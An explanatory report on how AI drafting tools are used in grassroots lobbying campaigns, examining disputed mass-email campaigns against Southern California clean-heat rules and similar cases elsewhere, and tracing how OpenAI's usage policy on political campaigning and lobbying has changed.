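# How AI model providers police grassroots lobbying and impersonation

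## How an advocacy letter gets from an AI model to a public official

Grassroots advocacy is a form of indirect lobbying in which a business or association that wants something from government gets members of the public to write to the officials concerned. A small industry sells software that finds willing people, drafts their messages, works out which official each person should write to, and delivers the messages. Several of these companies have now added large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which can write a new letter for every name on a list. The companies can rent a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or another developer instead of building their own.

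That means at least three businesses are involved in a letter that carries a private person's name. If the person never agreed to it, any of them might be held responsible, and each knows different things about how the letter was produced.

### Why the letters matter

Mail from constituents influenced lawmakers long before AI could write it. *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, 2017) reported a 2015 survey that asked about 190 congressional staff what would sway a lawmaker who had not yet made a firm decision. Of those staff, 92 percent said individualized emails from constituents would have some or a lot of influence, and 56 percent said the same of form emails. Both figures may be too high, because the staff were describing their own offices and a society of association executives helped fund the report. Those biases are less likely to explain the gap between the figures,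 and the added influence of individualized email is what vendors of AI drafting have to sell. The survey also found that 47 percent of staff (the report says "more than half") believed most campaigns of identical messages were sent without the constituent's knowledge or approval.

A letter is valuable to an official partly because writing it takes effort, which suggests that the sender cares about the issue. Most people don't make that effort in a given year. In a survey by IDEA (2025), a democracy institute at Ohio State University, 21.7 percent of respondents had contacted or tried to contact a member of Congress in the past year, and other estimates run from 8 to 15 percent. The California state senator Christopher Cabaldon, interviewed for Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, worries that AI can "make that effort zero". The interview was prompted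 by a disputed campaign in Southern California, in which an AI platform may have helped generate some 20,000 emails to an air quality agency.

### Who does what, and for what money

The client starts the campaign and pays for it. CiviClick, the vendor in the Southern California dispute, counts Fortune 500 corporations, trade associations, nonprofits and lobbying firms among its users. The client knows which decision it wants to influence and supplies the argument. It may also end up owning the supporters' names. One Click Politics promises clients on its *Advocate Acquisition* page that they keep every supporter they gain for later campaigns.

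The vendor builds and runs the software and is usually the best-informed party. It knows the client, holds the supporters' details, and can record what each supporter clicked and what text went out. Some vendors charge a subscription. The *VoterVoice* listing on Capterra, a software directory, gives a starting price of $5,000 per user per year. Others charge by results. OneClickPolitics' *Advocates & Actions* page offers a money-back guarantee on the number of new supporters, where they live, and the cost of each, with $2.50 as the example. A vendor paid per completed action earns nothing from a supporter who hesitates, so it has a reason to make agreeing quick, and a dishonest vendor has a reason not to ask supporters at all.

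The vendor's software sends a request to the provider's model through an API, an interface by which one program calls another, and gets text back. One campaign may draw on several providers. CiviClick's founder, Chazz Clevinger, said in Campaigns & Elections' *An AI-Powered Content Boom Is Coming to Advocacy* that the company's content came from "a proprietary blend of different AI technology platforms". A provider knows which account sent the request and what the vendor put in it. That might include a supporter's name and own words, or only an instruction to write another version of the same letter. Any agreement by the supporter happens on the vendor's web page, outside the exchange with the model.

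The model provider earns little from a letter campaign. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, at $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so 10,000 letters of 250 words come to roughly 3.3 million tokens, or $33. Sending 300 words of instructions with each request adds about $8. Requests that can wait are half price if sent in batches. Recruiting 10,000 supporters at $2.50 each would cost $25,000, about 600 times the $41 full price of generating the letters. A provider would therefore lose little revenue by refusing such work, but the work also brings in little to pay for checking it.

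The supporter provides a name and address, may add a sentence or two, and is usually unpaid. What they know about the campaign depends on the advertisement or web page that recruited them. The recipient gets a name, an address and a text, but cannot tell from the text who paid for it, which model wrote it, or whether the person named at the bottom has ever seen it.

### What the software does

Vendors' accounts of their own products are advertising, so they show what is on offer but are a poor guide to how well it works. The products they describe perform four functions.

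An AI model can help a supporter draft a letter. Quorum's *AI-Powered Personalization Is the New Standard in Grassroots Advocacy* (2025) describes a process in which the supporter answers a few prompts, such as why the issue matters to them, and the AI rewrites the answers into a letter that emphasizes the campaign's priorities. Quorum's client sets limits on tone and length. Supporters can still write their own messages, and Quorum stores every response for use in later outreach. The supporter and the campaign both shape the AI-drafted letter, with different aims, but it starts from something a real person typed.

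The second function is varying one message. The client gives CiviClick a default message, and the software can make it more conservative or more progressive, angrier or more logical, to suit the lawmaker who will read it. Clevinger told Campaigns & Elections that it could even write in a regional dialect, such as that of South Boston. OneClickPolitics, in its *Comprehensive digital advocacy solutions*, offers AI-written versions of an email and a "Message Rotator" that cycles through different subject lines and bodies. The selling point is the gap in the staff survey. CiviClick's *Grassroots Advocacy Software 101* warns clients that officials spot mass-produced language at once and can easily discount thousands of identical messages.

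Individually worded letters used to be expensive. *Lobbyists Tied to Microsoft Wrote Citizens' Letters* (Los Angeles Times, 2001) describes how a group with Microsoft funding organised letters to state attorneys general during the company's antitrust case, each on personalized stationery with its own wording and typeface. It reports that specialists typically charged $25 to $75 per letter, so 10,000 letters would have cost between $250,000 and $750,000. That price included finding and persuading the signers, so the fair comparison is with the $25,000 above, not the $33, but the drop is still steep.

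An advocacy campaign has to choose which officials to contact and which people will write to them. Quorum lets clients sort officials by voting history and policy stance, so that a message can go to the one with the key committee seat. CiviClick tags supporters by geography, interest and past activity, and will advertise for more if the client's own list is too short. In *AI and Political Lobbying*, published on Schneier on Security in early 2023, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued that effective lobbying combines precise writing with good targeting, and that AI then lacked only the targeting. Vendors now sell both in one product, although the targeting they describe relies on databases and client choices as much as on a model.

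In the last step, the software matches a supporter's address to the right official and delivers the message under the supporter's name. According to CiviClick, the supporter finishes and sends the message, and the company counts how many of the people who start one go on to send it. But delivery doesn't technically require the supporter's click, so a program could also send a letter without it.

### Four words that overlap

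Lobbying, in the ordinary sense, is trying to influence a decision on a law, rule or policy, as when an association employee asks members of Congress to support a pending bill. Legal definitions are narrower, and they vary from law to law. Under the US tax rule for charities, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, an organisation that sends a state agency detailed proposals for the agency's new rules is not lobbying, because the agency is not a legislative body. The same is true of letters to school boards, zoning boards and water districts.

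In grassroots advocacy, members of the public write to officials. The tax rule defines "grass roots lobbying" more strictly, as a communication that refers to specific legislation, takes a view on it, and encourages people to act. A newsletter that attacks a pesticide, mentions the bill in Congress to ban it, and tells readers to write to their representatives meets all three requirements. In a borderline example, the rule doesn't count a pamphlet with a coupon for readers to send to their legislators, printed with the words "I support a drug-free America", because it doesn't refer to a specific bill.

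Astroturfing is making a sponsored campaign look like independent public opinion. The name comes from Senator Lloyd Bentsen, who remarked in 1985, after insurance companies had prompted a flood of mail to his office, that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, the artificial grass. The Microsoft letters are a clear case. Americans for Technology Leadership, the group behind them, telephoned people on the pretext of a poll and mailed ready-written letters to those who sympathised. Its director first told the Los Angeles Times that people had received only a few bullet points, then conceded that the group wrote the letters. Earlier that year another group with Microsoft's support, Citizens Against Government Waste, had quietly distributed letters that were identical except for the signature. Those are harder to classify, because three hundred copies of one text are obviously part of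 a campaign, even if it isn't obvious who is funding it.

Impersonation is presenting a message as coming from a real person or organisation that did not authorise it. The standard example is the 2017 net neutrality comments to the US Federal Communications Commission, many of which were submitted in the names of people who had not agreed to them. In an odder case, Utah's attorney general received two of the prewritten Microsoft letters in 2001 with the typed names of dead people, which relatives had crossed out before signing the letters themselves. The sponsor had written the letters in dead people's names, but living people had then read and adopted them.

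### The example campaign

An invented case makes the differences easier to test. A regional water district proposes a rule that would make commercial car washes recycle most of their water. A trade association of car-wash owners opposes it and hires a vendor. The vendor's software uses a provider's model to draft 10,000 letters of about 250 words, each over a different resident's name, and emails them to the district's board before the vote. (Under the charity tax rule this would not be lobbying, since a water district is not a legislative body. The association is not a charity, so that rule would not govern it anyway, but the gap shows how much can turn on a definition.)

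One of the letters includes these sentences: "I have washed my van at the same place on Mill Road for eleven years. The owner cannot afford this rule. Please vote no." That letter could have come about in any of four ways.

| Variant | What the named person did | Did the person authorise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Edited letter | Read the draft, changed it and pressed send | Yes |
| Tick-box letter | Saw a sample and ticked a box allowing the vendor to send a letter in their name | Yes, within the limits of what the box covered |
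| Name-list letter | Nothing; the vendor took the name from a list and asked nobody | No |
| Invented-person letter | Nothing; there is no such person | Nobody could have |

Whether a letter impersonates someone depends on consent, but the finished text can be identical in all four cases. A board member who reads only the letter can't tell the cases apart, and neither can a model that receives only a request for a 250-word letter about car washes.

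The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, makes the same distinctions for public comments on federal rules in its advice, *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021). It defines mass comments by their volume, computer-generated comments by whether software produced the substance, and falsely attributed comments as those "attributed to people who did not submit them". All 10,000 car-wash letters are mass comments. Most are also computer-generated, though a supporter who rewrote the draft heavily might dispute that. Only the name-list and invented-person letters are clearly falsely attributed. An invented person has no identity to steal, but the board is still deceived about who is speaking. The Conference is concerned partly for the people whose names others use and partly for the agency, because a false name does most damage when the writer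 claims first-hand knowledge, such as having washed a van on Mill Road for eleven years.

Honest people will disagree about whether a supporter has authorised a tick-box letter, because the supporter saw a sample and the software then wrote a different version for each name. It seems fair to treat the letter as authorised if it keeps to the sample's position and adds no facts about the supporter. If the model made up the van, the supporter agreed to a letter but not to that sentence, and the board has received a false statement under a real person's name. Consent can also rest on a misunderstanding. Some of the people the Microsoft campaign phoned thought the state was asking for their views, and one who had signed a letter later wrote to apologise, saying "I sure was misled."

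The client may disclose or hide its part in any row of the table. Ten thousand residents might each edit and send a letter that doesn't mention the association that paid for the drafting. Nobody has been impersonated, but the board may still mistake an organised campaign for a spontaneous one. Or the association might print its name at the foot of every letter but take the signatures from a customer list without asking, so that the signatures are false even though the sponsor is disclosed.

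## The CiviClick campaign against Southern California's clean air rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, the smoggiest region in the United States. In June 2025 its board voted down two rules on gas heaters after the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing them. A political consultant had hired CiviClick to produce the emails, and some of the people named as senders later told the agency they knew nothing about them. This is probably the best-known dispute of its kind to involve a vendor of AI tools. Eighteen months after the vote, nobody has shown publicly that AI wrote the emails, or how many of the named senders had agreed to send one.

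### The rules, the consultant and the vote

Gas furnaces and water heaters emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The district's staff spent nearly two years on Rules 1111 and 1121, which would have encouraged a shift to electric heat pumps without banning gas heaters. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the rules set manufacturers a target of making heat pumps 30 percent of their heater sales by 2027 and 90 percent by 2036, with a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance. The district estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives, and $25 billion in health costs between 2027 and 2053.

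The Southern California Gas Company publicly opposed the rules, as did several Realtor associations and chambers of commerce. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the email campaign. He has his own firm and is a partner at California Strategies, a large lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the gas company's parent.

The fullest account of how the campaign worked is Campaigns & Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored interview with Klink and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, who called the campaign a six-month struggle. In the copy on its own site, CiviClick quotes Klink as saying that the company guaranteed its results. Halfway through the campaign, the district amended the rules, and its staff pointed out that people were commenting on the old version, so CiviClick did a second round of outreach. Klink said the company met its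 targets early both times. Clevinger said that outreach to over half a million people in the company's database of advocates produced more than 20,000 messages, or about four for every 100 people contacted. Some people may have sent more than one message across the two rounds, so there may have been fewer senders than messages.

On June 6 the board rejected the rules 7 to 5. People inside the agency later told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, because an agenda item normally draws only a handful of comments. But Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the newspaper's investigation, also describes other pressures on the board. The region's US Attorney had warned that his office would sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many opponents were worried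 about the cost of upgrading their homes. Klink told the newspaper that the emails were part of a larger effort, in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules.

Most of the people who call the emails decisive have an interest in saying so. Klink said that CiviClick made the "ultimate difference" in a sponsored article praising the company. Clevinger, who was selling the product, said "we won by one vote", but the vote was 7 to 5, so two members would have had to change sides for the rules to pass. The environmental groups that lost also have a reason to think the result illegitimate. The vote was close enough for the emails to have mattered, but it's hard to say whether they did.

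### What the agency's check can support

The agency's cybersecurity team wrote to some of the people named on the emails and asked whether they had submitted a comment or authorised someone else to send one for them. The wording was sensible because it covers both the edited letter and the tick-box letter in the car-wash example. Someone who remembered ticking a box could truthfully have answered yes.

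Takemura reports that the agency contacted 172 people and received five replies. Two confirmed they had sent letters, and three had no knowledge of them. The agency said it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch from these replies.

With three denials among five people, the sample is too small for the 60 percent denial rate to be much use as an estimate. If the five were a random sample of everyone named on the emails, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the share of disowned letters would run from roughly 15 to 95 percent. Three or more denials would occur only 2.5 percent of the time if the true share were 14.7 percent, as would three or fewer if it were 94.7 percent. Applied to 20,000 emails, the interval ranges from about 3,000 disowned letters to about 19,000.

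Even that range is too narrow, because the five people who answered weren't a random sample, and the other 167 may differ from them in whether they knew about their letters. Someone who learns from a government email that a stranger has used her name has more reason to reply than someone who did send the letter. Suppose only 17 of the 172, or 10 percent, knew nothing of their letters. The agency would still have got three denials and two confirmations if 18 percent of those 17 people replied and 1 percent of the rest did.

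The bias could equally be in the opposite direction. A person who has never heard of the air district may mistake its message for spam, while a real supporter would recognise the name. If 150 of the 172 knew nothing of their letters, reply rates of 2 percent among those 150 and 9 percent among the real senders would give the same five answers. If a campaign had invented a person, there would normally be nobody to reply.

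Of the 172 people the agency contacted, five replied. Three said they had no knowledge of their letters, and two said they did. If those replies were truthful, the share with no knowledge could be anywhere from 1.7 percent (3 of 172) to 98.8 percent (170 of 172), because nothing is known about the people who didn't reply. That range applies only to the people contacted, whom the published accounts describe as a small subset. If staff started with the emails that looked most suspicious, the share sent without the named person's knowledge may be lower in the rest of the batch.

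A Sierra Club campaigner also contacted people on the list and reached four, who all said they had not sent emails. Their answers add to the number of known denials, unless some of the four had already replied to the agency. They don't help much in estimating the percentage of people on the list who didn't send emails, because the Sierra Club had supported the rules and was looking for problems.

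Some of the emails also looked odd. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule his own staff had drafted. Several came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names. Planning Magazine reports that the agency examined language patterns and metadata and found the emails suspect before it wrote to anyone.

The shared address doesn't show that names were stolen, because a vendor that sends mail on behalf of supporters can send all of it from one account, whether or not the supporters agreed. But the agency can't use that address to verify who clicked to send each message. The thank-you to Nastri suggests that somebody sent a stock message to the wrong official, and that whoever approved it, if anyone did, wasn't reading closely. It doesn't show that a name was stolen either. The few direct denials are better evidence of that.

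### Calls for a criminal inquiry, and what followed

The Los Angeles Times published its investigation in early 2026, after obtaining the emails through public records requests. Environmental and health groups soon asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney, Nathan Hochman, to investigate. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* names consumer protection, identity fraud and public participation laws that may have been broken. The groups also put the names from the public records into an online search tool, so residents could look themselves up and report comments they hadn't made.

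In March, 22 state and local elected officials backed the request, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. They wrote to Bonta and four district attorneys, asking them to look into both this campaign and a similar one in the San Francisco Bay Area. That month, Takemura found that no formal investigation had begun, and neither Bonta nor any of the district attorneys appears to have announced one since.

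The rules went back to a committee after the 2025 vote, and by March 2026 the district had not said when it would return to them. Nastri told the board that the agency was considering a "more aggressive" check of the comments and a secure portal for future ones. By June it was also considering a system requiring human verification for every submission. The dispute prompted SB 1159, a California bill on AI-generated comments.

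In national coverage that month, quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026), Bloomberg reported that energy projects and green regulations had drawn high volumes of comments, often produced with the help of automation and AI. Some agencies, it reported, were considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written. Such systems would miss forged letters written without AI, and might screen out honest letters that supporters had asked AI to polish.

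New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, opened an inquiry after residents said that their names had appeared without permission on comments supporting Project Jupiter, a data center for Oracle and OpenAI. His office analysed all 17,419 comments on the project's air quality permit, along with the internet addresses they came from, rather than writing to a sample of people. *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments* (Bowling, 2026) reports the results that Torrez released in October.

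About 60 percent of the comments were copies of one form letter supporting the project. Most of these copies listed out-of-state phone numbers, and they came from some 9,000 internet addresses, most of which had submitted a single comment. Another 4,700 or so comments, mostly against the project, came from just 17 addresses. One computer had submitted 22 comments in the names of public officials, local governments and organisations, and several of those officials told Torrez that they hadn't written or authorised them. Torrez concluded that a "substantial share" of the comments did not come from members of the public acting on their own, but wrote that his findings did not establish who was responsible for any particular comment.

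In New Mexico, an investigator with the full records found problems on both sides within a few months but had not yet identified who was responsible. CiviClick is not involved in that case. If Bonta or a district attorney tried the same analysis in Southern California, CiviClick's records would probably be the most useful. Its software emailed the agency from the company's own address, so the company would hold any record of a supporter visiting a web page and clicking a button.

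### Similar denials in North Carolina and the Bay Area

In July 2025, a month after the South Coast vote, the seven commissioners of Forsyth County, North Carolina, began receiving emails in support of a gas pipeline. The pipeline company, Williams, wanted to lay 24 miles of new pipe beside its existing Transco line. *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) reports that one commissioner counted 1,000 to 1,500 nearly identical messages, which arrived at all hours and included one from an address beginning "sexdemon".

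The commissioners wrote back to some of the apparent senders. Dan Besse, a Democrat, told Carolina Political Review (*A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement. It backfired*, 2025) that nobody thanked him for replying, which was unusual, and that the handful of people who did answer all said they hadn't sent anything. The board's Republican chairman, Don Martin, said that earlier mass mailings had never produced such denials. Like the air agency's five replies, these denials come only from people who chose to answer. But Martin could compare them with previous campaigns, which makes it harder to attribute them to ordinary forgetfulness.

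Williams gave two accounts of what happened. A company representative told Soraghan that residents had used a web page, could check the draft, and had to send the message themselves. The representative added that "it's possible someone might forget they submitted a letter". But Mike Atchie, who handles community relations for Williams, told the commissioners that the company had asked outside "groups" to communicate with them. He said the senders had opted in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure", but didn't confirm that each one had agreed to the specific message about the pipeline.

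In Atchie's version, a person agrees to support something about energy, and months later software sends an official a letter in that person's name about a particular pipeline. This resembles the tick-box letter, but the consent is very broad. It would explain the denials even if nobody stole a list of names. It would also mean that the people named never authorised the letters in any sense a commissioner would recognise.

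Clevinger said CiviClick had only supplied the tool. "CiviClick does not run campaigns for anyone. We're a conduit," he told Soraghan, comparing the question to asking the head of an airline about an in-flight movie. He said a third company, which he couldn't name, had used the platform on Williams's behalf. Yet only weeks earlier, in the sponsored interview about Southern California, he had said that "we conducted aggressive omni-channel outreach" and called it grueling work. CiviClick may sell different services to different clients, but that interview is hard to reconcile with his claim that it runs campaigns for nobody. Williams thought CiviClick might be able to supply every sender's contact details, but Clevinger didn't answer when Soraghan raised this with him.

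The North Carolina emails backfired. In late August the commissioners, four Republicans and three Democrats, voted unanimously to ask federal regulators to deny the permit unless Williams resolved their safety and environmental concerns. Besse hadn't expected even a majority against the pipeline. Martin said the emails had made people wonder whether they could believe the company on other matters. The commissioners uncovered the problem before they voted because they read their own mail and could ask a Williams employee about it at a public meeting.

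The Bay Area case involved a different vendor, Speak4, which also advertises its use of AI. The Bay Area Council, a business association, hired it to build a platform for local voters to email the board of the regional air district. The emails called for more study of the economic effects of new rules. They went directly to board members, so other people tracking the rules could not see them until the Energy and Policy Institute, a group critical of the fossil fuel industry, obtained 85 of them through a records request, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents’ Identities*.

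Ten people named on the emails told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had neither sent them nor agreed to the use of their names. Caltrain's *JPB Board of Directors Meeting of April 2, 2026* (2026), a packet of letters to the commuter railway's board, includes a copy of the Chronicle's article from a rider who wanted Caltrain, then a member of the Council, to put pressure on the group. According to the rider's letter, the Council had issued a statement claiming that the people who denied sending emails were mistaken. If all ten disowned emails are among the 85, at least 12 percent of that batch is in dispute. That minimum is much higher than the one for Southern California, and it doesn't depend on assumptions about people who didn't reply.

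The Bay Area district's staff later recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by a year. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) found that the oil company Chevron, a member of the Council, gave the group about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council didn't answer Green's questions about what the money was for. The payment is poor evidence that Chevron funded the disowned emails, because one of them is dated November 2025 and the Chronicle had exposed the campaign by mid-March, before the payment.

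### Whether AI wrote the emails, who agreed and who paid

Whether AI wrote a comment is a separate question from whether the named sender agreed to it, since a supporter can willingly send an AI draft and a forger can copy one paragraph 20,000 times without AI. Much of the coverage treats the two as one question. KFI AM 640's *Bill Handel* (2026), a radio station's summary of the Los Angeles Times investigation, has the headline "20,000 AI-Written Emails Stopped A Law". The residents' search tool is called *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, although its text is more careful and mentions only "indications" that some of the comments may be fabricated or generated by AI.

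The evidence that the Southern California campaign used AI comes mostly from CiviClick's descriptions of its services. The company has billed itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", and CiviClick (2024) listed "AI-generated emails that target lawmakers" among its innovations. In the sponsored interview, Clevinger contrasted the campaign's "personalized 1-to-1 messages" with the form letters that other platforms send. Personalising 20,000 messages by hand would take a great deal of labour.

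Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that CiviClick did not use AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club says he is highly skeptical of the denial, but it could be true. Software has long been able to insert a name and a town, or rotate stock paragraphs, without a language model, and some supporters may have added their own sentences. The newspaper reported after its investigation that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI, and the agency reached no firm conclusion either. So far, the claim that the messages were AI-generated is a guess based on CiviClick's marketing.

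The guess is even weaker in North Carolina. Carolina Political Review concludes that Williams paid for an AI service to deceive officials. It also reports CiviClick's claim that legislative staff are 86 percent less likely to flag its AI-written messages as form emails. The Forsyth County emails were so alike that the commissioners spotted them at once, so either Williams didn't use CiviClick's AI writing tool or the tool worked badly.

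The evidence on consent is better, though small. Product Hunt's *CiviClick AI* profile describes a platform where "real constituents" contact officials, and Klink says the campaign made it easy for people to "voice their concerns directly". Clevinger's description of outreach to half a million people also implies that those named on the emails had responded to it. But the three people who answered the air agency, the few who answered the commissioners, and the ten in the Bay Area, where CiviClick was not involved, denied sending emails. Some of them may have forgotten, or clicked on something without taking it in. Someone paid per sign-up may also have made a few up. CiviClick could largely settle the matter by producing, for each person who denied sending an email, a record of when they agreed and what text they saw. It doesn't appear to have published any such records.

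A campaign can hide who paid for it even when every supporter is willing. Klink was open about his own part by August 2025, when the sponsored interview appeared, but the board had voted two months earlier. He has not said who paid him or how much, and he didn't answer the Los Angeles Times when it asked. Sempra is under suspicion because California Strategies represents it and Sempra's subsidiary opposed the rules. That is a reason to investigate but not proof, since California Strategies has more than 100 clients and Klink also has his own firm. Williams admitted its part once the commissioners asked, but the company between it and CiviClick remains unnamed. The Bay Area Council worked through a group called the Common Sense Coalition, and board members couldn't tell from that name that the Council's members include oil companies.

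Nobody appears to have publicly identified an AI model behind any of the three campaigns, and no provider appears to have said that it investigated, warned or banned CiviClick or Speak4 over them. If Clevinger's denial is true, providers had nothing to police in Southern California. Otherwise, a provider's model may have written thousands of letters against a clean air rule in the first half of 2025 for a company that openly sells lobbying software. Whether that broke the provider's rules would depend on whose model it was, because OpenAI and Anthropic prohibited different things.

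## OpenAI's ban on political campaigning and lobbying

If CiviClick had used an OpenAI model in Southern California, it would probably have broken OpenAI's rules even if every resident had agreed to send a letter. OpenAI has banned the use of its models for lobbying since at least February 2023, though that year it made an exception for grassroots advocacy. But it doesn't appear to have published a definition of lobbying, so vendors have some room to argue that their campaigns aren't lobbying.

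OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, prohibit using its services to manipulate or deceive people, "including any use for" a list of activities. The list includes "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilization means discouraging people from voting.

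OpenAI's ban appears to cover lobbying even when it doesn't manipulate or deceive anyone. A vendor could argue that the opening words limit the whole list to manipulation and deception, but that is hard to reconcile with the phrase "any use". It would also make the mention of lobbying nearly redundant, because the list already covers deceit and impersonation.

Customers who break the rules can lose access to OpenAI's models, and can appeal. OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, so it could cut off a vendor without deciding what counts as lobbying. It can also grant exceptions to particular partners, sometimes under written terms. The only example it gives concerns national security, intelligence and law enforcement, but an advocacy vendor could have a private exception too. In that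 case, an outsider who compared the vendor's product with the public rules would wrongly conclude that it broke them.

### How the rule changed

OpenAI used to review products before their developers launched them. Its policy's changelog goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that developers could not build tools to generate tweets or Instagram posts. For most of 2022, developers had to apply and wait for approval. That October, OpenAI told them they no longer had to wait if they followed the rules. On November 9 it stopped requiring them to register their applications and said it would look for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods".

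Before an advocacy vendor sent any letters, a reviewer could have asked how it obtained supporters' consent. Monitoring starts only once the product is running, though it sometimes leads to action. *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?* (2024) reproduces a warning in which OpenAI told an organisation to stop its political use immediately and threatened to suspend access if it hadn't done so within three days.

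In February 2023, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) listed "Political campaigning or lobbying" among the disallowed uses, with no qualification. A separate rule required products that simulated another person to have that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "parody". Chatbots depicting historical figures were exempt from this rule.

OpenAI revised the policy again in March, although its changelog has no entry for that month. According to Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics*, the new version banned building products for campaigning or lobbying. That August, Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* reported that OpenAI made an exception for use by "grassroots advocacy campaigns". FiscalNote, the company behind VoterVoice, used the same phrase in a note it added to a press release after OpenAI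 objected to the release.

It is unclear how far the exception went. It might have covered a trade association that pays for letters from willing residents, or OpenAI might have had only volunteer groups in mind. OpenAI did explicitly ban faking grassroots support. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), a study of when the chatbot refuses requests, reproduces the policy as it stood in early January 2024, which lists "Astroturfing, such as fake grassroots support" among deceptive activities. Under the written policy, a campaign's status in 2023 therefore depended partly on whether its support was real, which is close to the question of consent in the car-wash example.

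The ban also depended on volume. Kim Malfacini, who helped write OpenAI's rules, told the New York Times in 2023 that campaigns could use the company's tools and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here". *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the interview and notes that OpenAI revised its rules after the newspaper contacted it, to prohibit "generating high volumes of campaign materials". The developer who wrote the post asked what "scaled" meant, and whether a firm that writes fundraising emails for dozens of campaigns could use the model or only the campaigns themselves could. OpenAI's current rules still don't give a number.

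OpenAI rewrote the policy on January 10, 2024. The new text, quoted in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), banned "engaging in political campaigning or lobbying", including the production of campaign materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". The sentence contains no exception for grassroots advocacy. Five days later, in a statement on that year's elections, OpenAI (2024) said it would not let people build applications for campaigning and lobbying until it knew more about how effective its tools might be for personalized persuasion.

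The 2024 wording is hard to apply because the part about demographics could be either an example of what OpenAI banned or a limit on the ban. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on how researchers score attacks on AI models, checks several test requests against this wording, including one for persuasive scripts for calling constituents during a campaign. The paper first says that writing the scripts would be "a pretty clear violation", then concedes that it might be a violation only if the scripts targeted a particular population.

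That wording was probably in force during the Southern California campaign, because the changelog records only one revision between January 2024 and the board's vote in June 2025, and it concerned "prohibitions under applicable laws". On October 29, 2025, OpenAI replaced its separate rules for different services with a single policy. *Usage policies* (2025) dropped the reference to demographics and the word "astroturfing", contained no grassroots exception, and listed campaigning and lobbying in the same words that apply now. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), which summarizes the latest revision, lists no change on lobbying.

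### What OpenAI means by campaigning

OpenAI has published an explanation of campaigning but not of lobbying. Its help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, which was online by June 2026, defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, political party or ballot measure. The messages can be text, audio or images, and the advocacy can be direct or implied.

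Campaigns and "advocates" may use the models for work that people direct, such as preparing internal memos, summarising polls and public records, analysing data, translating the results into a budget or a policy, and brainstorming slogans. The models may also help draft or edit a speech or talking points that a person will deliver.

OpenAI bans using its models to create campaign messages at scale, automate outreach, or decide which person should receive which message. It also bans running a campaign chatbot for the public and connecting the messages to another company's distribution tools. Individualized messages are prohibited "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". The list of prohibited examples also includes fake testimonials, "fake voter letters, fake comments" and other astroturfing.

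In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) contrasted OpenAI's statements about "scaled" messages with its formal policy, which bans "any use" for political campaigning. The statements describe a narrower ban than the policy does. OpenAI would not count a campaign worker's request to tidy an internal memo as campaigning, although it is campaigning in the everyday sense.

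OpenAI's reason for the ban has also shifted. In 2024, the reason was uncertainty about how well personalized persuasion works, which research might resolve. In the help article, OpenAI instead wants to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) similarly keeps the ban in place while campaigns, companies and policymakers develop norms. It is harder to know when society has had enough time to adapt, and OpenAI hasn't said how it would decide.

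Neither reason fits advocacy letters very well. Personalized persuasion is part of the problem when a vendor tailors a letter's tone to the politician reading it. But a false letter mainly misleads an official about how many people care, and even a badly written one could do that. The need for time to adapt is more relevant, since public agencies are only starting to work out how to verify the letters they receive.

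Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who advises campaigns on AI, told the Washington Post that OpenAI's rules can seem arbitrary or contradictory. For example, he said a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting it, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026).

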